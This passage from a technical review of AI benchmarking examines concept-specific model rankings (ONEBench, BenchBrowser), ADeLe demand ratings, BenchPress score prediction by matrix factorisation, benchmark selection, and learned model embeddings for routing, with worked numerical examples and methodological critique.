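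The annotators may also have been generous. "Renaissance painting" got an average precision of 0.93, yet the examples shown for it include not only a question about the Mona Lisa but also a sentence about paint melting in the sun and a question about the colors in a wall mural.

### Keyword sets against random sets

If AI models have different specialities, a ranking on one concept should differ from the global ranking by more than chance. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by retrieving sets of three sizes for each of the 40 language concepts and comparing them with random sets of the same sizes. The table gives the average Kendall's tau with the global ranking.

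| Items in the set | Random sets | Keyword sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

At every size, rankings from keyword sets differ more from the global ranking than rankings from random sets do, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that AI models specialize. The difference is modest. With 1,000 items, a random set orders about 3.5% of pairs of AI models differently from the global ranking, and a keyword set orders about 8.5% differently.

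The last row casts doubt on the explanation. A set of 10,000 is more than a quarter of the scored items in the language pool, which can't contain that many about perfume or volcanic eruptions. Most of the items in these sets must be only loosely related to the concept, or not at all, so knowledge of the concept can't account for much of the 0.07 gap that remains.

A more likely cause is that similar items tend to come from the same benchmarks. Text embeddings reflect wording and format as well as subject, so a search that finds one HellaSwag how-to article will probably find many more. The keyword set then over-represents that benchmark's format and metric. It may also over-represent some of the AI models. Only MMLU and the arithmetic test GSM8K have results from both HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard. HellaSwag has results only from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the legal and medical tests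 have results only from HELM. A keyword set with few items from MMLU or GSM8K therefore provides little evidence for comparing HELM's models with the leaderboard's. A thousand similar items also carry less independent information than a thousand random ones, which makes the ranking noisier.

A better control would be random sets with the same number of items from each benchmark as the keyword set. Another useful test would be to split the items on one concept in half and check whether the halves agree with each other more than with equally large sets on other concepts. Ghosh and colleagues don't report results for either test.

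The paper also reports how far the five and ten AI models that rank highest overall on the visual pool move when ranked on single concepts. They moved by about eight places on average, a statistically significant shift. But the model in first place can only stay there or fall, so noise alone would also push the leaders down. Without random sets for comparison, the test can't separate noise from specialization.

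### When the topic stays the same but the format changes

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later search tool, provides more direct evidence that format matters. The tool searches 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. A language model writes three example questions that would test what the user wants, and the tool looks for items close to those rather than to the user's own words. The language model then removes results that are plainly off topic. For academic subjects, writing examples raised the share of the top 20 results that were at least partly relevant from 76% to 89%. For specific uses, such as tips on winter gardening, it made no real difference (57% and 56%).

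Diddee and colleagues tested whether such results rank AI models correctly on topics that already have a specialist benchmark. They kept only topics where human judges had found the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average. For each topic, they ranked eight models on the benchmark and on the retrieved items, using random subsets of the benchmark to allow for the smaller number of retrieved items. The two rankings agreed well for some topics and were nearly reversed for others. For example, models that led on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge could fall almost to last place on HellaSwag items about the religion. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in format and scoring, and to benchmarks that use the same name for different skills. The test covered only eight models, but the result supports the view that part of the gap in ONEBench's experiment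 comes from the mix of benchmarks.

*BenchBrowser* also shows that the supply of items is uneven. For requests to write a function in Python, 87% of the retrieved items were fully relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, so a ranking for "programming in Go" might rest mostly on items in other languages. Relevance is also hard to judge. The ten practitioners who rated the results agreed only slightly to moderately, with a kappa between 0.10 and 0.29 depending on the kind of query.

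Other recent tools compose tests differently. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks with a shared set of categories, and users filter by label. *One-Eval* (2026) selects whole benchmarks to match a plain-language request, drawing partly on a curated gallery of 77, and pauses so that the user can make corrections. The system in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) builds a new 200-item test from a request. Human reviewers and AI judges both gave seven of its 16 tests perfect marks for fit with the request. However, every AI model has to take a new test because it has no stored results, so this approach loses ONEBench's main advantage.

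### Rating what an item demands

One can describe an item by what it takes to answer it rather than by its topic. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics to do this and named the resulting set of rated items ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it.

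Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the rubrics describe levels up to "5 or above". GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with it averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The arithmetic problem about perfume would presumably be rated above 0 for quantitative reasoning and close to 0 for knowledge of chemistry.

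Zhou and colleagues then estimate an AI model's ability on each scale separately. For natural science, for example, they group the items by level of demand, leaving out any item with a higher demand on another scale. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level. As in IRT, the model's ability is essentially the level at which its expected score is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B's estimated ability in natural science was 4.3, based on 3,785 items.

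Changing the mix of easy and hard items has little effect on this figure. Llama answered 62% of the items correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 item, Llama's score would drop below 40%, but the share correct at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same. The estimate also uses only one AI model's results, so adding new models to the comparison can't change it, though it can change Plackett-Luce weights and ordinary IRT abilities.

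In exchange, the scale depends on the rubrics and on the AI model that applies them. Half the weight in fitting each curve goes to an imaginary point at level 20, where Zhou and colleagues make the strong assumption that every AI model fails. Ability estimates above 5, which some AI models receive, therefore depend partly on that assumption.

The ratings predict AI models' results on new items. For each of 15 AI models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict success from an item's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). AUROC was 0.84 for new items from tasks in the training data, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks.

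A classifier using text embeddings scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar ones. It is a weak baseline because it averaged GloVe word vectors, a much older technique than the networks in ONEBench or *BenchBrowser*. A Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions was stronger, matching the demand ratings on familiar tasks but falling to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. Demand ratings therefore have only a small advantage over the best alternative on unfamiliar tasks, though Zhou and colleagues report that both alternatives did much worse on new benchmarks.

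Computing time differs much more. Training the classifier on ratings took four seconds per AI model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. The items have to be rated only once. Running an AI model on the whole collection takes the most computing time, from a few processor-hours to thousands. A reduced version with 6,179 items cuts this to somewhat more than a third and gives nearly the same ability estimates.

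Demand ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its makers intended. In a 2026 article, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the abilities they actually measure. The science test SciBench had the highest overlap, at 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. The standard is strict, since a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its items cover a wide enough range of demand.

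ADeLe is too coarse for the biochemist because its single scale for natural science can't separate immunology from botany. A sensible way to combine it with keyword search would be to search for the topic first and then discard items that demand little scientific knowledge. The collection is also aging. The strongest AI model tested, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the items correctly, and the ADeLe Team has called for new versions to keep up with newer systems.

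### Later work on demand ratings

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) extends ADeLe by giving its levels a more concrete meaning. It starts from ADeLe's ratings and estimates the share p of the world's population that would get each item right. The level is then -log(p) in a chosen base. In base 10, an item that one person in ten could answer would be at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred could answer would be at level 2. To estimate p, the paper uses a language model to adjust results from particular groups of people to the whole world, and errors in that adjustment would shift the scale.

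*KLEAR* (2026) uses just two scales. GPT-5.4 rated 7,340 Korean exam questions on the knowledge they require and on the work of applying that knowledge to the case. A keyword search misses this distinction. GPT-5.4 saw each question's correct answer and a worked solution, which should make hidden requirements easier to spot.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories but simpler ratings. A language model marks which of 35 abilities, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving, each mathematics item needs, and experts check a tenth of the marks. An IRT model then estimates the abilities of 41 AI models from their answers. It predicted results on unseen items with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten items, and any narrow keyword search will have the same problem.

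As evidence that the 35 abilities are real, Zhang and colleagues report that estimates of the same ability from two benchmarks usually agree, with a median rank correlation of 0.66. But AI models that are good at algebra tend to be good at geometry too, so estimates of two different abilities might agree almost as well. The correlation of 0.66 would show that the labels identify separate abilities only if it were clearly higher than the correlation between estimates of different abilities.

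## BenchPress: filling in the score table by matrix factorisation

ONEBench and ADeLe require data on which items an AI model got right, but developers usually publish only one score per benchmark. BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research released in June 2026, works with those published scores. It predicts the missing cells of a score matrix from the measured ones. If the predictions are accurate enough, a developer can run a few benchmarks on a new AI model and estimate the rest instead of paying to run them all.

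BenchPress predicts missing benchmark scores by collaborative filtering, a method from recommender systems. A film service, for example, has a table of users' film ratings, most of them missing, and predicts a user's rating from those of people with similar tastes. In BenchPress, AI models take the place of users and benchmarks take the place of films. Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues applied collaborative filtering to language models' scores in 2024. The BenchPress formula comes from a 2009 article on recommender systems by Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky.

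### The data

Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with a few recent AI models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected every score in the developers' release documents. Those documents also give scores for rival models, so they searched the rivals' documents too, and continued until they found no new models. They filled some of the gaps with scores from six leaderboards.

That produced the table of 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks described in the first section. The filtered version has 84 AI models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores (a fill rate of 23.3%), an average of 31 scores per AI model. Filtering removed near-duplicates, such as the same AI model at several reasoning settings, because a predictor could otherwise copy a score from an almost identical row.

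### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for finding how many numbers it takes to describe each AI model in such a table. It splits any complete table into a sum of rank-one tables, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation as a single rank-one table can, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

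Take four invented AI models and two tests, with scores measured from each test's average:

| | Scores | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, -0.5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | -0.5, 0.5 |
| C | -2, -1 | -1.5, -1.5 | -0.5, 0.5 |
| D | -1, -2 | -1.5, -1.5 | 0.5, -0.5 |

The first component separates the strong AI models from the weak ones, and the second shows which test each model does relatively better on. The squared scores add up to 20, of which the first component contributes 18 and the second 2, so the first explains 90% of the variance and the second 10%. The singular values are the square roots of 18 and 2. Keeping only the first r components gives the table of rank r that is closest to the original, as measured by squared error.

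### The evidence for two factors

SVD needs a table with no missing scores, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the largest complete sub-tables in their data. They then subtracted each benchmark's average from its scores and measured how much of the variance the leading components explain.

| AI models | Benchmarks | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
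| 7 | 10 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These sub-tables are so small that two components would explain much of the variance even if the scores were random. After the averages are subtracted, a table with six AI models has at most five components, so the largest two must explain at least 40% of the variance. With four benchmarks, the largest two must explain at least half. The sub-tables also include only combinations of models and benchmarks popular enough to leave no gaps. They are consistent with two factors but are weak evidence for them.

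The whole table provides better evidence. To handle its gaps, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a matrix completion method called Soft-Impute. It puts rough guesses in the empty cells, computes the SVD, keeps the first r components, replaces the guesses with the values those components give, and repeats until the values settle. To choose r, they hid some known scores and measured how well the method predicted them with different values of r. The error was lowest at r = 2 for both raw scores and logits.

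A hidden score might be easy to predict if the table contains a close relative of the AI model it belongs to. BenchPress therefore removed the 17 newest AI models and predicted a third of each one's scores from the other two thirds and the scores of older AI models. Rank two was still best on logits, but on raw scores ranks one, two and three did about equally well.

The rank with the lowest held-out error shows how many factors the data can support, which may be fewer than the AI models really have. Each extra factor adds 217 numbers, one for each AI model and each benchmark, and there are only 2,604 scores to estimate them from. At this fill rate, adding a factor for a third ability could make the predictions worse even if that ability is real.

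Some other tables need more factors. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) reports how many components are needed to explain 90% of the variance in three tables. Two were enough for 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, but six were needed for 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and eight for 118 AI models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. Part of the difference comes from the method, because Smola gave every benchmark the same variance, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos let benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more in their sub-tables. Their rank of two also describes only one table, as it stood in May 2026, and they say that a third factor may emerge as the table grows.

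### The algorithm

BenchPress predicts scores in four steps.

1. Take the logit of every percentage score. Other scores, such as ratings from the programming contest site Codeforces, stay as they are.
2. Standardize each benchmark by subtracting the mean of its measured values and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Fit a formula with offsets and two factors to the measured cells, and use it to fill in the missing ones.
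4. Undo the standardization and the logit to get back to ordinary scores.

For AI model m and benchmark b, the formula in step 3 is

predicted x_mb = g + (a_m - g) + (c_b - g) + u_m · v_b

Here g is the mean of all the measured values, a_m is the AI model's mean and c_b is the benchmark's mean. The vectors u_m and v_b hold two numbers each, and u_m · v_b is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The method chooses the vectors that minimize

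sum over measured cells of (x_mb - predicted x_mb)² + λ × (sum of all |u_m|² + sum of all |v_b|²)

The term with λ penalizes large vectors, and BenchPress sets λ to 0.1. Without this term, an AI model with few scores could get an extreme vector that fits those scores perfectly but predicts its other scores badly.

Since step 2 makes every benchmark's mean zero, g and c_b are zero, and the prediction is a_m + u_m · v_b. Step 4 restores each benchmark's difficulty by undoing the standardization. The formula therefore describes each AI model with three numbers: its mean and the two entries of u_m. This is one more than in the rank-two description that did best in the test with Soft-Impute, which has no offsets.

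Finding all the vectors at once is hard because the formula multiplies unknowns together. Alternating least squares avoids the problem by holding the benchmarks' vectors fixed and solving for the AI models' vectors, which is ordinary regression with a penalty. It then holds the AI models' vectors fixed, solves for the benchmarks' vectors, and repeats. With a single factor, the update for an AI model would be

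u_m = (sum of r_mb × v_b) / (sum of v_b² + λ)

where r_mb is what remains of each score after subtracting the offsets. If an AI model has remainders of 0.5 and -0.2 on two benchmarks whose v values are 1 and -1, then u_m is 0.7 / 2.1, or 0.33. Without the penalty it would be 0.35. The result can depend on the random starting values, so BenchPress averages the predictions from ten starts.

This example uses invented numbers to show the calculation for one cell. An AI model scores 80% on a benchmark whose logits have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The logit of 80% is 1.39, which becomes 1.10 after standardization. Subtracting the AI model's mean of 0.6 leaves 0.50 for the factors to explain. If u is (0.5, -0.4) and v is (0.8, 0.5), then u · v is 0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20. The remaining error is 0.30, which adds 0.09 to the sum of squares.

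If the score were missing, BenchPress would predict it from the same numbers. The prediction would be 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 on the standardized scale, or 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.12 in logits. The sigmoid of 1.12 is 0.754, so the predicted score would be 75.4%, which is 4.6 points too low.

### How accurate the predictions are

The error in that made-up example equals BenchPress's median error, 4.6 points. To measure the median error, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each AI model's known scores, predicted them from the rest of the table, and repeated this with different random halves. Predicting the benchmark's average for every AI model gave a median error of about 10 points, and predicting from only an AI model's average standing, using raw scores, gave 8.2.

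The BenchPress paper compared 84 combinations of transformations and prediction methods. Some regression methods were about as accurate as BenchPress, but they left at least 14% of the cells blank because too few AI models had taken both benchmarks involved. With the prediction method held fixed, the logit reduced the median error from 5.95 points to 5.20 in the tests used to choose settings. The cut-offs for including AI models and benchmarks made only a moderate difference, with median errors between 3.8 and 4.9 points across all the alternatives tried.

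For someone choosing between two AI models, the order matters more than the exact scores. BenchPress put pairs in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs that were not tied. Many of these pairs are easy to order because the table includes models as far apart in ability as GPT-5.5 and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. Identifying the leaders is harder. On a typical benchmark, 72% of the AI models in the true top tenth were also in the predicted top tenth.

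### Choosing which benchmarks to run

A developer who can run only a few benchmarks will want the ones that best predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them greedily, starting with the single benchmark that gave the lowest median error across the table, then adding the best remaining one at each step. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), Codeforces ratings, MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). Predicting scores from these five gave a median error of 3.93 points.

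When the choice was limited to cheap benchmarks, the five selected were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot, and the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2026. With these, the median error rose only to 4.55. The best of all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks lowered it by less than 0.1.

Both figures make the method look more accurate than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn that the lists are not permanent recommendations. They also counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, which lowers the median appreciably when five scores out of an average of 31 are revealed.

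Smola ran a stricter test, using the scores of some AI models to choose benchmarks and then predicting the scores of other models. The measure was R², the share of the variance in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting each benchmark's average, and a negative value is worse. On an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 AI models and 49 benchmarks, the estimated correlations implied that the five benchmarks chosen to explain the most variance would reach an R² of 0.756, but the actual result was -0.085. None of the six selection methods was significantly better than choosing at random.

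This doesn't refute the median error of 3.93 points, because R² squares the errors, so a few large ones can lower it sharply. Smola also used a simpler predictor, a linear regression based on the correlations between benchmarks. But the result suggests that a table this sparse isn't enough to reliably identify the best five benchmarks. On the complete MMLU table, the five selected subjects were expected to reach an R² of 0.921 and reached 0.920. Even there, the choice of subjects mattered little, since five random ones reached 0.890.

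Smola also asked what a good selection of benchmarks should aim for. One approach, borrowed from sensor placement, is to maximize information. Its simplest version keeps adding the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst, which may not help predict any others. Another version favors benchmarks that the others predict well, but these need not be good predictors themselves. In the table pooled from nine leaderboards, this version usually first picked the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks together appeared to explain 95% of the variance in that score, yet on its own it predicted them with an R² of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for MMLU's astronomy questions.

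A better rule is to score a selection by how well it covers every benchmark. Smola recommends a method called facility location, which takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any chosen benchmark and aims to maximize the sum. Suppose there are three benchmarks, and geometry has a correlation of 0.9 with algebra and 0.5 with history. Choosing geometry gives a total of 2.4, which is 1 for geometry itself plus 0.9 for algebra and 0.5 for history. Adding history raises the total to 2.9. If algebra's correlation with history is no higher than geometry's, adding algebra instead raises it only to 2.5, because geometry already covers algebra well.

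Across 32 comparisons on 11 tables, facility location was never significantly worse than the information-based methods or random choice, and it was significantly better in about half. Careful selection helps most when the budget is very small. On the text-embedding tasks, facility location beat random choice by 0.157 in R² with one task selected but by only 0.023 with five. Accounting for length can matter more. When selection was limited to 1% of MMLU's questions, a version that weighed each subject's value against its length reached an R² of 0.836, compared with 0.373 for one that ignored length.

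### Predicting new AI models

In practice, a developer with a new AI model can fit BenchPress only to the scores of older models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 AI models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each, they fitted BenchPress to the models released before it, revealed a few of its scores at random and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

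Revealed scores again count as errors of zero, which badly distorts the figure for ten revealed scores. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so when ten are revealed, ten errors are zero by definition and the median is the smallest of the other eleven, about 0.5 points. The figure for five revealed scores is more trustworthy because the typical AI model in this test has 34 scores, but it is still lower than the error on the scores BenchPress had to predict.

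### When the predictions fail

BenchPress's errors are about 40 times larger for some AI models than for others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, some by comparing errors across AI models or benchmarks and others by deleting part of the data and checking whether the errors grew.

Benchmarks were harder to predict when scores on them varied widely, when few AI models had taken them, and when no other benchmark correlated closely with them. A benchmark's subject made no detectable difference to how hard it was to predict. Deleting every other benchmark on the same subject did not significantly increase prediction errors, so BenchPress does not seem to need other mathematics tests to predict a mathematics score.

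BenchPress predicted scores less accurately for AI models that had few scores, scored low, or were not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Errors also rose when the table had no similar AI model, or none released recently. BenchPress is therefore least reliable for an unusual new AI model, which is also when a developer would learn most from running the benchmarks.

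High correlations between benchmarks can be misleading in a table this sparse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched each of 132 benchmarks with the benchmark it correlated with most strongly. The median of these correlations was 0.97, but some are based on only five AI models. With five data points, two unrelated benchmarks will show a correlation stronger than 0.88 in either direction about one time in twenty, so a search through dozens of candidates will often find one by chance. Their example is GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web search, which have a correlation of 0.99 across five AI models, all near the frontier.

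To show which predictions are reliable, BenchPress uses small neural networks that estimate the size of each prediction's error. Their inputs include how much several prediction methods disagree and how many related scores the table contains. Among the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points.

The same estimates give each prediction a range, about 27 points wide, that should contain the true score 90% of the time. A prediction of 75% would have a range of roughly 61% to 89%, which on many benchmarks would include both mediocre and excellent AI models. The ranges are this wide even though the median error is only 4.6 points, because half of the errors are larger than that and some are much larger.

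### Other tables

Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on two tables built from other people's data. On results from HELM, with 83 AI models and 207 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points, 30% lower than the 4.12 points from guessing each benchmark's median score. On Every Eval Ever, a community collection from which they took 653 AI models and 498 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 2.89 points, 59% lower than the 7.00 points from guessing. In August 2026 they updated their own table to 129 AI models and 253 benchmarks, on which the median error was 4.43 points.

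### Rival predictors

A language model can also predict missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 an AI model's known scores and the results of the five most similar AI models, then asked it to fill in a missing score. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt included the real names of the AI models and benchmarks. When they replaced the names with labels, the error rose to 4.70, almost the same as BenchPress's 4.63. The names may let GPT-5.5 use information about an AI model's reputation, but they may also simply let it recall some of the published scores.

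In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced an earlier method, observational scaling laws, which summarizes each AI model by a few capability values computed from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and uses them to predict its results on other tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted it to their table by using the eight benchmarks with the most scores and filling in the gaps, and got a median error of 5.94 points. When they filled in the whole table first, the error was 12.17 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because the method was meant for nearly complete data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that it is better suited to predicting a strong AI model's scores when the table contains only weaker models.

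In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) instead used MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters that dates from October. They trained it on more than a million artificial tables with missing cells, most of them of low or moderate rank. Each of its eight layers passes information between the cells in a row and then between the cells in a column. It fills every gap in a real table in one pass, without further fitting.

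They tested it on four tables that Smola had released, giving it up to 15 scores for each new AI model. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in units of each benchmark's standard deviation.

| Table | Size | Fill rate | MatrixFormer | Linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, early 2026 | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
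| Text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer does better than the linear predictor on the sparse tables and slightly worse on the fuller ones, perhaps because its training gives it expectations that matter only when data are scarce. The linear predictor is the one Smola used, not BenchPress's alternating least squares. On the BenchPress table it did about as badly as predicting each benchmark's average, so MatrixFormer's lead there is over a weak baseline. On the pooled leaderboards, a single extreme score in one of the ten test groups accounts for much of the gap. Without that group, the errors are 0.602 and 0.637. Saha and colleagues did not compare MatrixFormer with BenchPress's own method, so it is not clear which fills in benchmark scores better.

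### What the two factors seem to be

The fitted vectors have no meaning on their own, because rotating all the u and v vectors by the same angle leaves every product u · v and the penalty unchanged. No amount of data could therefore identify a unique set of vectors, which is known as an identifiability problem. To choose one rotation, Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed the table at rank two and then computed its SVD.

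The first factor looks like general capability. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score highest on it, while Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B score lowest. All 133 benchmarks have loadings of the same sign, and no benchmark dominates. The models' ranking on this factor has a correlation of 0.89 with their ranking by average standardized score. Filling in missing scores could have created some of this agreement, but in the measured scores alone, results on 131 of the 133 benchmarks still rise with the factor.

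The second factor contrasts coding and long documents with web search and competition mathematics. Several Claude models from 2024 and 2025 are at the coding end. The opposite end includes both GPT-5.4 and Gemma 3 1B, so the factor doesn't follow a model's overall strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret it as a difference between domains, and mention other research that links it to how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested.

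The age of the benchmarks may also matter. The mathematics end includes AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, both held after the release of all five AI models at the coding extreme, so some of the scores behind the contrast may be BenchPress's own predictions. A later section covers other interpretations of such factors, from studies of correlations between benchmarks.

### Predicting a score and measuring ability

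BenchPress predicts an AI model's published scores, which is not the same as measuring its ability. If developers' reports are too favorable, or a benchmark is badly made, accurate predictions will reproduce the fault. Showing GPT-5.5 the AI models' names cut its prediction error by a quarter, even though a name doesn't measure what a model can do.

The formula also doesn't place AI models on a common scale. An AI model's offset, a_m, is its average standing among the AI models scored on the same benchmarks, so, like a win rate, it depends on which models it is compared with. An AI model that is average among the strongest models has an offset of zero, and so does one that is average among weak models. The factors can correct for this when BenchPress predicts a score, but the offsets are not estimates of ability.

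## Learned vectors for AI models: EmbedLLM and its successors

BenchPress gives each benchmark a vector, which it can estimate only once several AI models have scores on that benchmark. The same method works on single items, using a table with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. But factorisation alone can't fill the empty column for a new item that no AI model has answered. EmbedLLM, which Richard Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by computing an item's vector from its text. It still learns a vector for each AI model, called a model embedding.

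### From an item's text to a probability

The formula is simplest in IrtNet, a successor to EmbedLLM from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compact Representations of LLM Abilities via Item Response Theory*. AI model m has a vector θ_m, and item q has a vector α_q and a number β_q that is larger for harder items:

P(m answers q correctly) = sigmoid(α_q · θ_m - β_q)

This is the IRT curve with several abilities instead of one. Each entry of α_q is a slope for one of the abilities. (With a single ability, the item's difficulty would be β/α.) Here is an invented example with two AI models and two dimensions:

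| | Model A, θ = (2, 0.5) | Model B, θ = (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra item, α = (1, 0.2), β = 1 | 75% | 57% |
| Medical item, α = (0.2, 1), β = 0.5 | 60% | 77% |

For A on the algebra item, the calculation is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 - 1 = 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is 0.75.

Training looks for the values that minimize the cross-entropy, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the predicted probability:

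loss = - sum over measured cells of [y log p + (1 - y) log(1 - p)]

A's cell for the algebra item adds 0.29 to the loss if A gets the item right and 1.39 if A gets it wrong. Each training step changes θ_m by a small multiple of (y - p) × α_q. If B gets the algebra item wrong and the multiple is 0.5, B's vector moves from (1, 1.5) to about (0.71, 1.44), and its predicted chance of getting the item right falls from 57% to 50%. The first entry changes five times as much as the second because the item depends on it five times as much.

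IrtNet uses a neural network to compute each item's α and β from its text embedding, instead of storing them. The network and the AI models' vectors are trained together. For a new item, the formula can use the network's α and β to predict how every AI model will do without running any of them. The weakness is that items with similar wording get similar predictions. Changing one number in an arithmetic problem may make it much harder while barely changing its text embedding.

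EmbedLLM uses a slightly different formula. It shrinks the text embedding to the same number of entries as the AI model's vector, multiplies the two entry by entry, and feeds the products to a small classifier. If the classifier just takes a weighted sum, the result is again a dot product.

### EmbedLLM's data and accuracy

Zhuang and colleagues collected the answers of 112 open AI models to 36,054 items from ten benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA. Every model answered every item, so the dataset tests prediction for new items. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) removed about 3,000 items as duplicates or near-duplicates, some of which differed only in the order of the answer options. If a random split puts one copy in the training data and the other in the test data, the test item isn't really new, so published accuracies on this dataset are probably a little too high.

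The usual baseline is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which predicts an AI model's result on a new item by averaging the model's results on the training items with the most similar text embeddings. Chen and colleagues trained each method on 29,673 items and tested how well it predicted right or wrong answers on 3,000 others. kNN's predictions were correct 64.7% of the time, EmbedLLM's 70.6% and IrtNet's 72.2%.

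With only 1,000 training items, Chen and colleagues measured a much larger lead for IrtNet, 69.9% to EmbedLLM's 60.8%. But in *LOCUS*, Patel, Cocke and Joshi (2026) measured 70.1% for IrtNet, 69.5% for EmbedLLM and 69.3% for kNN with 1,024 items from the same collection. IrtNet's apparent advantage with little data is therefore probably due more to how each group trained the baselines than to IrtNet's design.

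The same approach works on long coding tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted results on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using text embeddings from 17 language models. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.82 for all of them, so the choice of language model made little difference.

### Choosing which AI model should answer

The main use of these vectors is routing, which means sending each query to the AI model most likely to answer it correctly. In the example above, a router would send the algebra item to A and the medical item to B. Routing accuracy is the share of queries that the chosen AI model gets right.

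Chen and colleagues reported a routing accuracy of 67.4% for IrtNet, 60.2% for EmbedLLM and 62.1% for Avengers-Pro, a router that groups similar items into clusters. IrtNet includes a network that blends the outputs of 40 parallel sub-networks. Replacing these with one ordinary network of the same size lowered routing accuracy to 64.0%, but accuracy at predicting whether a model would answer correctly fell by only 0.9 points.

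A good deal of IrtNet's lead comes from one benchmark, ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems on which nearly all the AI models score close to zero. Chen and colleagues excluded ASDiv from another experiment because its scores might be noise. IrtNet's routing accuracy on it was 66.7%, compared with 34.9% for EmbedLLM and 12.1% for Avengers-Pro. Judging by the published percentages, ASDiv supplies 198 of the 3,000 test items, so it accounts for about 3.6 of the 5.3 points by which IrtNet beats Avengers-Pro and 2.1 of the 7.2 points by which it beats EmbedLLM. Finding the few AI models that can do these problems is a success for a router, but it may reflect a quirk in how the answers were graded.

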